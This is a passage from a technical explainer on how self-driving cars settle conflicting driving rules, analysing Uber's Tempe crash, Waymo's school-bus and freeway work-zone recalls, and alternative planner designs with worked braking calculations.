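Uber defined an emergency as one in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or by exceeding 5 m/s³ of jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this second began. If, after the second, braking within both limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had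 not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

These conditions conflicted, because an emergency was by definition something that braking within the limits could not prevent. One second later the car was closer, so braking within the limits could work only if the hazard had changed, for example because the person had stepped aside. If she was still in the way, the car would not brake hard.

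The hold is just as costly for the car doing 15 m/s with a person 20 metres ahead. After one second the car is 5 metres away, and full braking from there reduces its speed only to

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 5} = 12.0 \text{ m/s}.$$

Without the hold, the car stops 5.9 metres short. Even a half-second hold leads to an impact at 5 m/s. Under Uber's protocol, the impact speed would be above 12 m/s, because the car would slow only gradually over the last 5 metres.

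The jerk limit was also a serious problem at Tempe. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if Uber had removed the hold but kept both limits, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives about 22 mph.

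The safety driver was supposed to compensate for these weaknesses. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers, the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

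The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems. The second reason is a missing rule order in the hardware. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and, by NTSB's description, the system worked for pedestrians only up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph.

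### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber first shortened the action suppression hold, then removed it, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's system used new radar frequencies, and an agreed procedure determined which system had priority. Uber also put a second employee back in each car.

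In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Better path prediction accounted for most of the improvement, since a car that brakes that early does not have to handle an emergency.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph.

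### Why engineers hold the brakes back

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms would lead to unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Other vehicles ran into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these crashes to false alarms.

Owners of ordinary cars report many incidents of unnecessary braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes an investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that ran from February 2022 to 29 June 2026. It counts about 25,900 reported incidents, or roughly one for every 27 cars, though reports had fallen to 19 in 2025. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case without requiring action from Tesla, but said this was not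 a finding that no defect exists. The braking came from cruise control and driver-assistance functions, not from automatic emergency braking. Drivers usually cancelled it by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

The reports about Honda are fewer but more serious, and they do concern automatic emergency braking. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of CR-V and Accord cars to an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. It had received 1,294 consumer complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the alleged defect, including those reported by other sources. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system. It is unclear whether this investigation is still open. A second analysis, NHTSA's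 *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles and cites 475 reports and three crashes. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a page on a car-complaints website, listed this second analysis as pending in December 2025, with no recall.

NHTSA's investigation of false braking in Freightliner trucks was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* lists 24 reports involving a crash, 13 involving an alleged injury and one involving a death. The Paccar recall covers more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks whose radar software fails to save its settings and falls back on a default that places the radar too far to the left. A vehicle in the left lane can then appear to be in the truck's way.

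All these figures are complaints or reports, so they don't establish how often false braking causes a crash. They do make Uber's concern reasonable. Whether the hold was a reasonable response depends on the cost of each kind of error. If $p$ is the probability that the hazard is real, $C_m$ the cost of missing a real one and $C_f$ the cost of braking for nothing, the car should brake when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

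If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that braking is needed exceeds about 1%. An engineer who accepts that ratio must also accept many unnecessary hard stops.

Waiting can improve the evidence, but the useful wait is often short. Suppose a planner that runs ten times a second gets a spurious obstacle in 1% of its cycles, at random. If one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the car brakes for nothing about every ten seconds. If the rule needs three detections in a row, this happens about once in 28 hours, but the rule delays braking by 0.2 seconds. In the 15 m/s example, the car can still stop in time after that delay. However, real false alarms can repeat from cycle to cycle. A shadow under a bridge may look like an obstacle until the car has passed it, and even a full second of waiting may not reveal the error.

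The car can also slow down while it checks. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during the one-second hold and fully afterwards, it hits the person in the example at 6.3 m/s instead of 12. If the alarm was false, the driver behind has to react to only a second of moderate braking. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (Kikot, 2023) describes a rule with a similar purpose at the Russian company Sber Automotive Technologies. The planner extends every obstacle more than 12 metres away by an extra 25 centimetres. The car therefore slows down before an obstacle it may have to drive round, which gives the software more time to recognise it.

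### Rules about what to ignore

Kikot's planner can react to another road user by ignoring it, driving round it, giving way or following. It computes several trajectories before it selects one, so it is not a first-match list, but the first of these reactions would affect such a list too. To ignore a road user means to drive as if it did not exist. If a rule removes an object before the planner checks its list, the guard of rule 1 stays false for that object, however close it is. With $I$ for "an ignore rule applies to this object", rule 1 acts on the object only when

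$$G_1 \wedge \neg I.$$

The second condition is a hidden guard. An engineer reading the six rules won't find it because it is in another part of the software.

One of Kikot's rules was meant to keep the car from braking for pedestrians who did not intend to walk in front of it. The rule ignored any pedestrian who overlapped an area drawn under the car. The first version of the area made the car ignore a pedestrian it should have reacted to, so the team made the area smaller. This correction went too far, and the car braked needlessly for another pedestrian, so the team extended the area at the sides.

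Another rule was a temporary measure. The software had been developed for driving in towns, and on motorways it braked whenever another car overtook and pulled in ahead. While engineers spent a few months building a new speed controller, the software was set to ignore any car in front that was moving sufficiently faster than the self-driving car and not slowing down. This is reasonable as long as the other car keeps pulling away. If it brakes, the rule no longer applies, but the self-driving car may by then be very close behind it.

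The most controversial rule lets the self-driving car ignore another vehicle at a junction if the car will reach the collision point at least 2 seconds before that vehicle. On a test ground, Kikot's team had the car turn left through dense oncoming traffic, in which every fifth car stopped to let it through. The rule improved the result in 30 of 260 cases. Kikot argues that hesitant self-driving cars can create danger, but warns that using the rule indiscriminately may lead to dangerous driving and recommends it only for certain situations. He doesn't report how close the cars came to each other.

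The rule depends on the self-driving car completing its turn as planned. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres from the collision point and travelling at 15 m/s. It will arrive in 4 seconds, and the self-driving car will arrive in 1.8. The margin is 2.2 seconds, so the planner ignores the oncoming car and turns. If a person then steps into the side street and the self-driving car has to stop across the oncoming lane, the other car is 33 metres away. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the self-driving car at 7.5 m/s. Rule 1 can't help, because the self-driving car is already standing still.

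An engineer could filter out ignored objects only for the lower rules and give rule 1 the unfiltered measurements, much as Autoware does with its separate emergency braking. Rule 1 would then also react to people whom the ignore rule had correctly filtered out, so some of the needless braking would return.

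## When the rules are ranked wrongly: school buses and freeway work zones

Rule 1 applies only in the last second and a half before a collision. The rest of the time, the order of the rules below it determines what the car does when two of them apply, and a mistake in that order can go unnoticed for a long time. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its cars because they prioritized one concern over a more important one. In June 2026 it named the same kind of error as a possible cause of a different problem.

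Waymo's recall reports describe what the cars did and what the company changed, but not whether engineers wrote the ranking by hand or a neural network learned it. Waymo's word "prioritize" could describe either. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each school-bus violation, but the recall report Waymo filed a week later gives only an outline. The short rule lists below are therefore reconstructions that show how a hand-written program could fail in the same way.

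### A taxi that made way for a parked bus

A school bus that is letting children on or off flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, where many of the incidents happened, drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is normally useful because a bus can't pull away from the kerb if a taxi is stopped in front of it.

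According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, the two concerns collided as follows:

1. A school bus stops with its signals on, and the taxi stops or slows down for it.
2. The prediction software estimates what the bus and the other vehicles intend to do.
3. From this estimate, the software concludes that the taxi may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
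4. Clearing the way takes precedence over staying stopped, so the taxi drives on while the bus's signals are still on.

Waymo's cars already had the feature, but they began to behave like this only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back.

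A rule list can reproduce this with two lines:

- If the car is in a priority vehicle's way, move on.
- If a school bus has its signals on, stay stopped.

Suppose the guard of the "move on" rule is true when the prediction software gives at least a 50% chance that the bus is trying to leave. The old software gives 5% for a bus with its stop arm out, so only the "stay stopped" rule applies, and the taxi waits. The new software gives 60% in some scenes. Both guards are now true, and the taxi moves off because "move on" is higher in the list. Write $P$ for "a priority vehicle is waiting for the car to move" and $S$ for "school bus signals are on". The taxi stays stopped only when

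$$S \wedge \neg P,$$

and the release changed how often $P$ was true. An engineer who compared the two rules before and after the release would find no difference, because nobody had edited them.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars that passed school buses. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and it updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

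According to the recall report, the updated software no longer ranks moving out of the way above "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus. In the two-line list, this means swapping the lines. Waymo could also have tried to correct the prediction, but swapping the lines is safer because the taxi then stays put whatever the software predicts about the bus.

If an ambulance comes up behind the taxi after the swap, the taxi blocks it until the children have boarded, because "stay stopped" now ranks first. The taxi should stay stopped if the only way forward leads past the children, but not if it could pull over to the kerb without passing the bus. The word "appropriately" may allow such exceptions, though the report doesn't describe any.

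Waymo also points out that the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout. In the six-rule program, similarly, rule 1 would still be above both of the new rules. This is real protection, but it is weakest beside a bus, where a child can step out from a place that no sensor can see. Suppose the taxi pulls away at 2 m/s². After 16 metres it is doing 8 m/s and needs 4 metres to stop. If a child appears 3 metres ahead, the taxi hits the child at

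$$\sqrt{8^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 3} = 4 \text{ m/s}.$$

A taxi that stays where it is doesn't have to detect a child. One that keeps moving can come close to children, as happened in the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to investigate. The taxi came out of a side street, drove past students who were getting off a school bus, turned left across the front of the bus and then passed the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

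### What happened after the school-bus fix

The ranking error probably didn't cause every violation, even before the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the ranking across all cities. At least seven of the Austin violations therefore had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count.

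Waymo considered the update sufficient and declined the district's request to keep its cars away during school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district replied that five violations had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that a fix was in place. This is weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The district's spokesperson later told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall, which is stronger evidence. The district had documented 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026.

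The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of these later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software from an office: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

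A better ranking would not have prevented this, because the assistant's answer made $S$ false, and a rule whose guard is false has no effect wherever it is in the list. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, which gives some idea of the human record behind Waymo's claim that its cars now handle school buses better than people do.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March. When the NTSB investigation began, the safety researcher Philip Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem.

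In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy works. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Although most of the incidents happened after the update, it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it. If the update had halved the rate, and NHTSA had counted incidents over a period four times as long after it as before, two-thirds of them would still have happened after the update. Some incidents may also have had nothing to do with the ranking, like the one involving the wrong answer from Novi. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes.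 Until it does, the evidence shows only that the update did not stop the violations.

### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

The second recall concerns cars that drove into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of these seven cars, said in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that it accelerated to about 70 mph in the construction lane.

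Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car misjudges a closure, the next one will probably do the same. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. Waymo's only quick remedy was to restrict freeway driving, which it did after each group of incidents.

The report attributes the entries to wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, though a passenger would experience them the same way. The table below shows what a two-rule list does when another hazard, such as a slow car merging ahead, gives the car a reason to enter the closed lane.

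| Does the software recognise the work zone? | Which rule is higher? | Does the car enter? | What would prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | stay out of the work zone | no | – |
| yes | avoid the other hazard | yes | a new order |
| no | stay out of the work zone | yes | better recognition |
| no | avoid the other hazard | yes | both |

Three of the four combinations end with the car among the cones. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the car's records of what it had recognised at the time. Waymo's explanation uses "and/or", so it covers all three, and different cars may have failed for different reasons. The causes are even harder to distinguish if the software weighs factors against each other, because uncertainty about a work zone then has the same effect as a low weight for work zones.

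Waymo is more definite about Phoenix, where it reports that the cars did not recognise the ramp signs, so the open question is mainly about the Bay Area. Waymo used the same "and/or" in the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and kept it in the amended version of 2 July. By then, the company had written and installed a correction.

The correction doesn't settle the question either, because it addresses both faults. It improves the recognition of work zones, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and makes the car slow down when it detects it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to give remote assistants more ways to help.

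It is easy to see how a reasonable-looking rule could steer a car into a closed lane. Rule 5 of the six-rule program requires the next lane to be clear, and a lane behind a row of cones is usually the clearest on the road. Suppose a car on a freeway is doing 29 m/s when another car merges 40 metres ahead at 20 m/s. If "move away from a merging car" is higher than "stay out of a work zone", the car swerves between the cones. With the opposite order it stays in its lane and slows down, which takes a deceleration of only

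$$\frac{(29-20)^2}{2 \times 40} = 1.0 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

To avoid a small problem, the car swerves into a work zone at 70 mph (31.3 m/s). Rule 1 can stop it short of a stationary lorry or a road worker only at speeds up to 24 m/s, so a wrong order further down the list has put the car where the top rule can't prevent a collision. The lower speed in Waymo's correction matters because below 24 m/s, rule 1 can stop the car in time, whichever fault brought it into the work zone.

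### October and November 2026

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software. But its cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

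On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two incidents the DMV cited. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV noted that Waymo had taken corrective action after the incidents in May. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

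Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Recall 26E086, on closed freeway lanes, still had no final remedy at the end of November, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until there is one. It imposed similar restrictions after NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on cars that might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

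The recurrence makes it less likely that a wrong order fully explained the problem in May. Waymo had told NHTSA that work zones now ranked above other freeway hazards, so if the software applied that ranking, a car that recognised a closure should have stayed out. The cars may still have failed to recognise some closures. Alternatively, the June correction may have covered only construction zones, while some lanes were closed in ways that the software did not count as construction. The November recall refers to "closed freeway lanes", a broader category, but Waymo has not published a cause that would decide between these explanations.

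The incident on Interstate 280 is a different sort of problem, involving a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews time to remove debris or clear a crash further on. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

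The six-rule program would have done better here, but only by luck, because its car would stay behind the police just as it stays behind a slow tractor. OpenCDA's order, which puts lane changes first, might have the car try to pass both. Neither order is right for both vehicles. The programmer has to add a rule for police vehicles above the rules for following and changing lanes, with a guard that is true when a patrol car weaves from lane to lane. It is unknown whether Waymo's software lacked such a rule, ranked it too low or failed to recognise the manoeuvre.

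### A police officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall, 26E087, concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the crash that led to it. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

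An ordered rule list would produce the same behaviour even with the officer's signal at the very top, so this may not be a ranking error, although it looks as if the car ranked a clear junction above the signal. Suppose the top rule's guard is "an officer is signalling stop" and a 15-metre lorry passes in front of the officer at 10 m/s. The lorry hides the officer for at least 1.5 seconds, or 15 planning cycles. The guard is false throughout, so the program moves on to whatever rule lets the car go.

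The rule has to remember the officer's signal, so its guard should be "an officer has signalled stop and nobody has released the car since". This is a stronger version of the hysteresis that Nilsson assumed for his robots. An officer may drive away without waving anyone on, so the programmer also has to decide when the order expires. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The newspaper doesn't report how the update works.

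### Why road tests miss a wrong order

The school-bus recall is the clearest of these cases because Waymo identified both the old ranking and the change that exposed it. The order of two rules affects the car only when both their guards are true and no higher rule applies. Otherwise the car drives the same way under either order, so even a long test drive can't reveal a wrong order unless it includes such a situation.

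Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Their software included the feature for priority vehicles for at least some of that distance. The first known school-bus failure happened about a week after the new release reached most of the fleet.

Some invented numbers show how both facts can be true. Suppose "move on" and "stay stopped" are both true in one of every 100,000 encounters with a school bus. The chance of never seeing the conflict in 10,000 encounters is

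$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

A team that tested the software on 10,000 school buses would probably see no errors, even though the rules were in the wrong order. If a new way of predicting intentions raised the frequency of conflicts between the rules to one in 500 encounters, the same test would produce about 20 conflicts, and the car would get all of them wrong.

A short test after a correction has the same weakness. Austin's school district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district official as saying that two or three more violations followed. A four-hour test can show that a car stops for a bus with its stop arm out, but it is unlikely to include the traffic that makes a second guard true.

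An engineer who changes one guard must recheck every rule whose guard might be true at the same time. The five guards of the six-rule program form 10 pairs, which an engineer can check in an afternoon. A program with 100 guards has 4,950 pairs. Changing one guard affects 99 of them, but a change to the prediction software may affect many guards at once. If 20 of the 100 guards use predictions, 1,790 pairs need rechecking.

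A computer can do much of this work on recorded drives. For each pair of rules, it runs the planner on the same recordings with the rules in each order and lists the moments when the chosen action differs. If the action never differs, the recordings contain no evidence about the order of that pair, and the team has to construct a scene in which both guards are true. Where the actions do differ, a person still has to decide which was right. For the taxi with a school bus in front and an ambulance behind, the answer may depend on whether there is room at the kerb, which neither order of the two rules takes into account.

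## Settling conflicts without a fixed rule order

No fixed order of rules works for the taxi caught between a school bus and an ambulance. Researchers have built planners that settle such conflicts by attaching exceptions to each action, choosing the most cautious of the actions the rules produce, or comparing the outcomes of the possible manoeuvres.

### Reasons and exceptions

In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) wrote 35 driving rules in s(CASP), a logic language that answers queries much as Prolog does. Each action has reasons for taking it and exceptions that block it. For example, the car has a reason to change to the left lane if an obstacle other than a vehicle is within 20 metres in its own lane, and the car can swerve round it but can't drive over it. It also has a reason to change if the route calls for the leftmost lane. In both cases, the exception is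 that the left lane is occupied. The car can't accelerate if it is above the speed limit, the lane ahead isn't clear, or the light is red.

With $R_a$ for "there is a reason for action $a$" and $E_a$ for "an exception to action $a$ applies", the program allows the action when

$$R_a \wedge \neg E_a.$$

Here the programmer chooses the exceptions instead of getting them from the rules higher up, and moving a rule within the file doesn't change which actions the program allows.

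This works well when the car has to merge left. An occupied left lane both blocks the lane change and gives a reason to brake, so the two actions never compete. But the programmer has to arrange every such pair. If a crate is 15 metres ahead, within the car's stopping distance, and the left lane is clear, then as written, one rule gives a reason to brake and another gives a reason to change lane. Kothawade and colleagues say the car then chooses the best of the possible actions, but they don't explain how. In one of their test scenes, the expected response is to change lane if possible and brake otherwise, which is again a priority order.

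The exceptions also depend on what the car has detected. The program treats a lane as clear when it has no evidence of anything in it, even if the cameras have missed a motorcycle there. Kothawade and colleagues argue that their system will in theory never make a wrong decision if its rules and input are correct, but the Tempe crash showed how hard that condition is to meet. Exceptions can still catch some bad input. If the cameras misread a 35 mph sign as 85, the program can use the lower of the limit it read and a reasonable speed for that kind of road.

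Kothawade and colleagues tested the program on hand-labelled street scenes from a public dataset, not on a moving car. On a laptop processor, the program took 0.41 seconds on average, and up to 0.87 seconds, to process a city scene. The design allows for one decision per second, which is too slow for an emergency such as the person 20 metres ahead. But the program can print the reasons for each decision, including the exceptions it looked for and did not find.

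*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a related planner by Han and colleagues, which looks up the traffic laws that apply to a scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break one. The planner must still act when this removes all the manoeuvres.

### The most cautious action wins

When several actions are possible, a planner can take the most cautious one. Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2024), in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving*, built a planner that does this for a test car at the University of Waterloo. Its rules have no order. Every rule whose condition is true proposes a behaviour, and the planner keeps the proposals with the most conservative manoeuvre. There are seven possible manoeuvres, including an emergency stop, yielding, following a vehicle and holding a speed.

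In their example, the car is approaching a junction at 35 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. There is a stop line, and a pedestrian is on the crossing. One rule proposes driving at 50, another proposes slowing to a halt at the end of the lane because of the pedestrian, and a third proposes slowing to a halt at the stop line. Slowing to a halt is more conservative than driving on, so the first proposal is rejected. The other two differ only in where to stop, and a second, smaller set of rules selects the stop line.

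This planner ranks manoeuvres instead of rules. Its seven manoeuvres form only 21 pairs, compared with 54,285 for its 330 rules for choosing a manoeuvre. An engineer can add a rule without deciding where it belongs in an order, because the rule's action determines its priority. In the school-bus conflict, the "stay stopped" rule would override the "move on" rule even if nobody had compared the two rules. The six-rule program would mostly drive the same way under this method, because its rules are already ordered roughly from the most cautious action to the least.

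An algorithm built the 330 rules from 683 scenes that experts had labelled with the correct behaviour, adjusting the rules until they gave the right answer in every scene. If no rule proposed the right behaviour for a scene, the algorithm added a rule that proposed it with no conditions. If a rule proposed the wrong behaviour, the algorithm added a condition to its guard, and it discarded any rule that no longer applied to any scene. When the car later made a mistake on the road, the team could find the labelled scenes that led to it, add a corrected scene and run the algorithm again.

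About a third of the rules (111) call for an emergency stop, mainly to keep the car within its operating limits. Of these, 63 only check that the input data make sense.

Bouchard and colleagues tested the car on 110 km of public roads, including 84 left turns without a protected signal. The rules could produce up to 300 decisions a second, while the rest of the software typically ran at 10 a second. The safety driver intervened 58 times, or about once every 1.9 km. Roughly 64% of the interventions happened in situations outside the operating limits, such as encounters with bicycles and heavy vehicles that the prototype could not detect. The other 36%, about 21 interventions, came from the cautious design. At some junctions the software could not tell whether another vehicle was parked or moving slowly, so the car waited in case that vehicle had priority. If the vehicle was parked, the car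 kept waiting until the safety driver intervened.

With a safety driver on board, such a deadlock costs a few seconds. In other places the cautious action can cause a crash. Suppose the car is crossing a junction at 8 m/s, with 10 metres to go before it is clear, when its light turns red. A car on the cross street is 30 metres away and doing 15 m/s. If the self-driving car continues, it is out of the way in 1.25 seconds, and the other car arrives after 2. If it brakes fully, it stops after 4 metres, in the other car's path. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² hits it at

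$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 7.5} = 10.2 \text{ m/s}.$$

The planner would choose to stop, because stopping ranks as more cautious than driving on. The programmer can prevent this by adding "and the car is not yet in the junction" to the guard of the stopping rule. AUTO-DISCERN uses the same kind of exception, which the programmer has to anticipate.

### Ranking outcomes with a rulebook

Stopping in the junction can be dangerous, depending on where the other car will be two seconds later. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank outcomes instead of actions. They developed the method at the self-driving company nuTonomy, which used it on its cars. The planner considers many possible trajectories, along with the movements of other road users, and scores each trajectory against a set of requirements.

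Censi and colleagues call these requirements rules, but they have no "then" part. Each is a function that scores a trajectory 0 if it complies and higher the more it violates the requirement. For a speed limit, the score might be the time the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it might be the energy the car transfers to their bodies. A planner that can't avoid a collision then still chooses a slower one over a faster one, which Uber's emergency braking did not do in 2018.

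A rulebook is a set of such requirements with a partial priority order. One requirement may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave their order open. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives collision avoidance and the correct use of turn signals as a ranked pair, and the safety of property and the safety of animals as an open one. With $r(x)$ for how badly trajectory $x$ violates requirement $r$, and $r' \succ r$ for "$r'$ ranks above $r$", $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every $r$,

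$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } r' \succ r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In other words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it has to do better on something more important.

Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its sensors pick up a concrete block only 20 metres ahead. Full braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, so the car hits the block at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} = 8.9 \text{ m/s}.$$

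The oncoming lane to the left, across a double solid line, is empty. If the car and the block are each 1.8 metres wide, moving 2 metres sideways is just enough to miss the block. Doing this in the one second available takes a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², which a dry road allows. The scores below assume the car spends 3 seconds across the line.

| Requirement, highest first | Brake in the lane | Swerve across the line |
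|---|---|---|
| No collision (impact speed) | 8.9 m/s | 0 |
| Stay off the double line (time across it) | 0 | 3 s |

The swerve is worse than braking on the double line but better on collisions. Collisions rank above the double line, and nothing ranks above collisions, so the swerve is better overall and the planner chooses it. The six-rule program can only brake, because the time to collision is 1 second and rule 1 acts before the program considers a lane change. A planner that takes the most cautious action would brake too.

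A rulebook also helps the taxi between the school bus and the ambulance. Suppose it requires the taxi not to pass the bus and not to block the ambulance. If there is room at the kerb, pulling over violates neither requirement, so it is better than staying put or driving past the bus, whichever requirement ranks higher. The ranking matters only if there is no room to pull over.

Some rankings are harder to defend. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one facing the wrong way in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane. With deceleration limited to 3.5 m/s², a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions equally, the car swerved into the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked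 above other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. The second ranking reduces the company's liability, but the car crashes at a higher speed and with more force. Censi and colleagues think society should settle such priorities through regulation after a public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 requirements. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. They regard only the placement of human safety at the top as not open to debate. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for planners, presents its rankings only as baselines, because the right priorities depend on the situation, such as whether an emergency vehicle is approaching.

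### Finding the best trajectory

A rulebook determines which of two trajectories is better, but the planner still has to find a good one. If each of $N$ requirements can be met or given up, there are $2^N$ combinations, which is 64 for six requirements and more than 32,000 for nuTonomy's 15.

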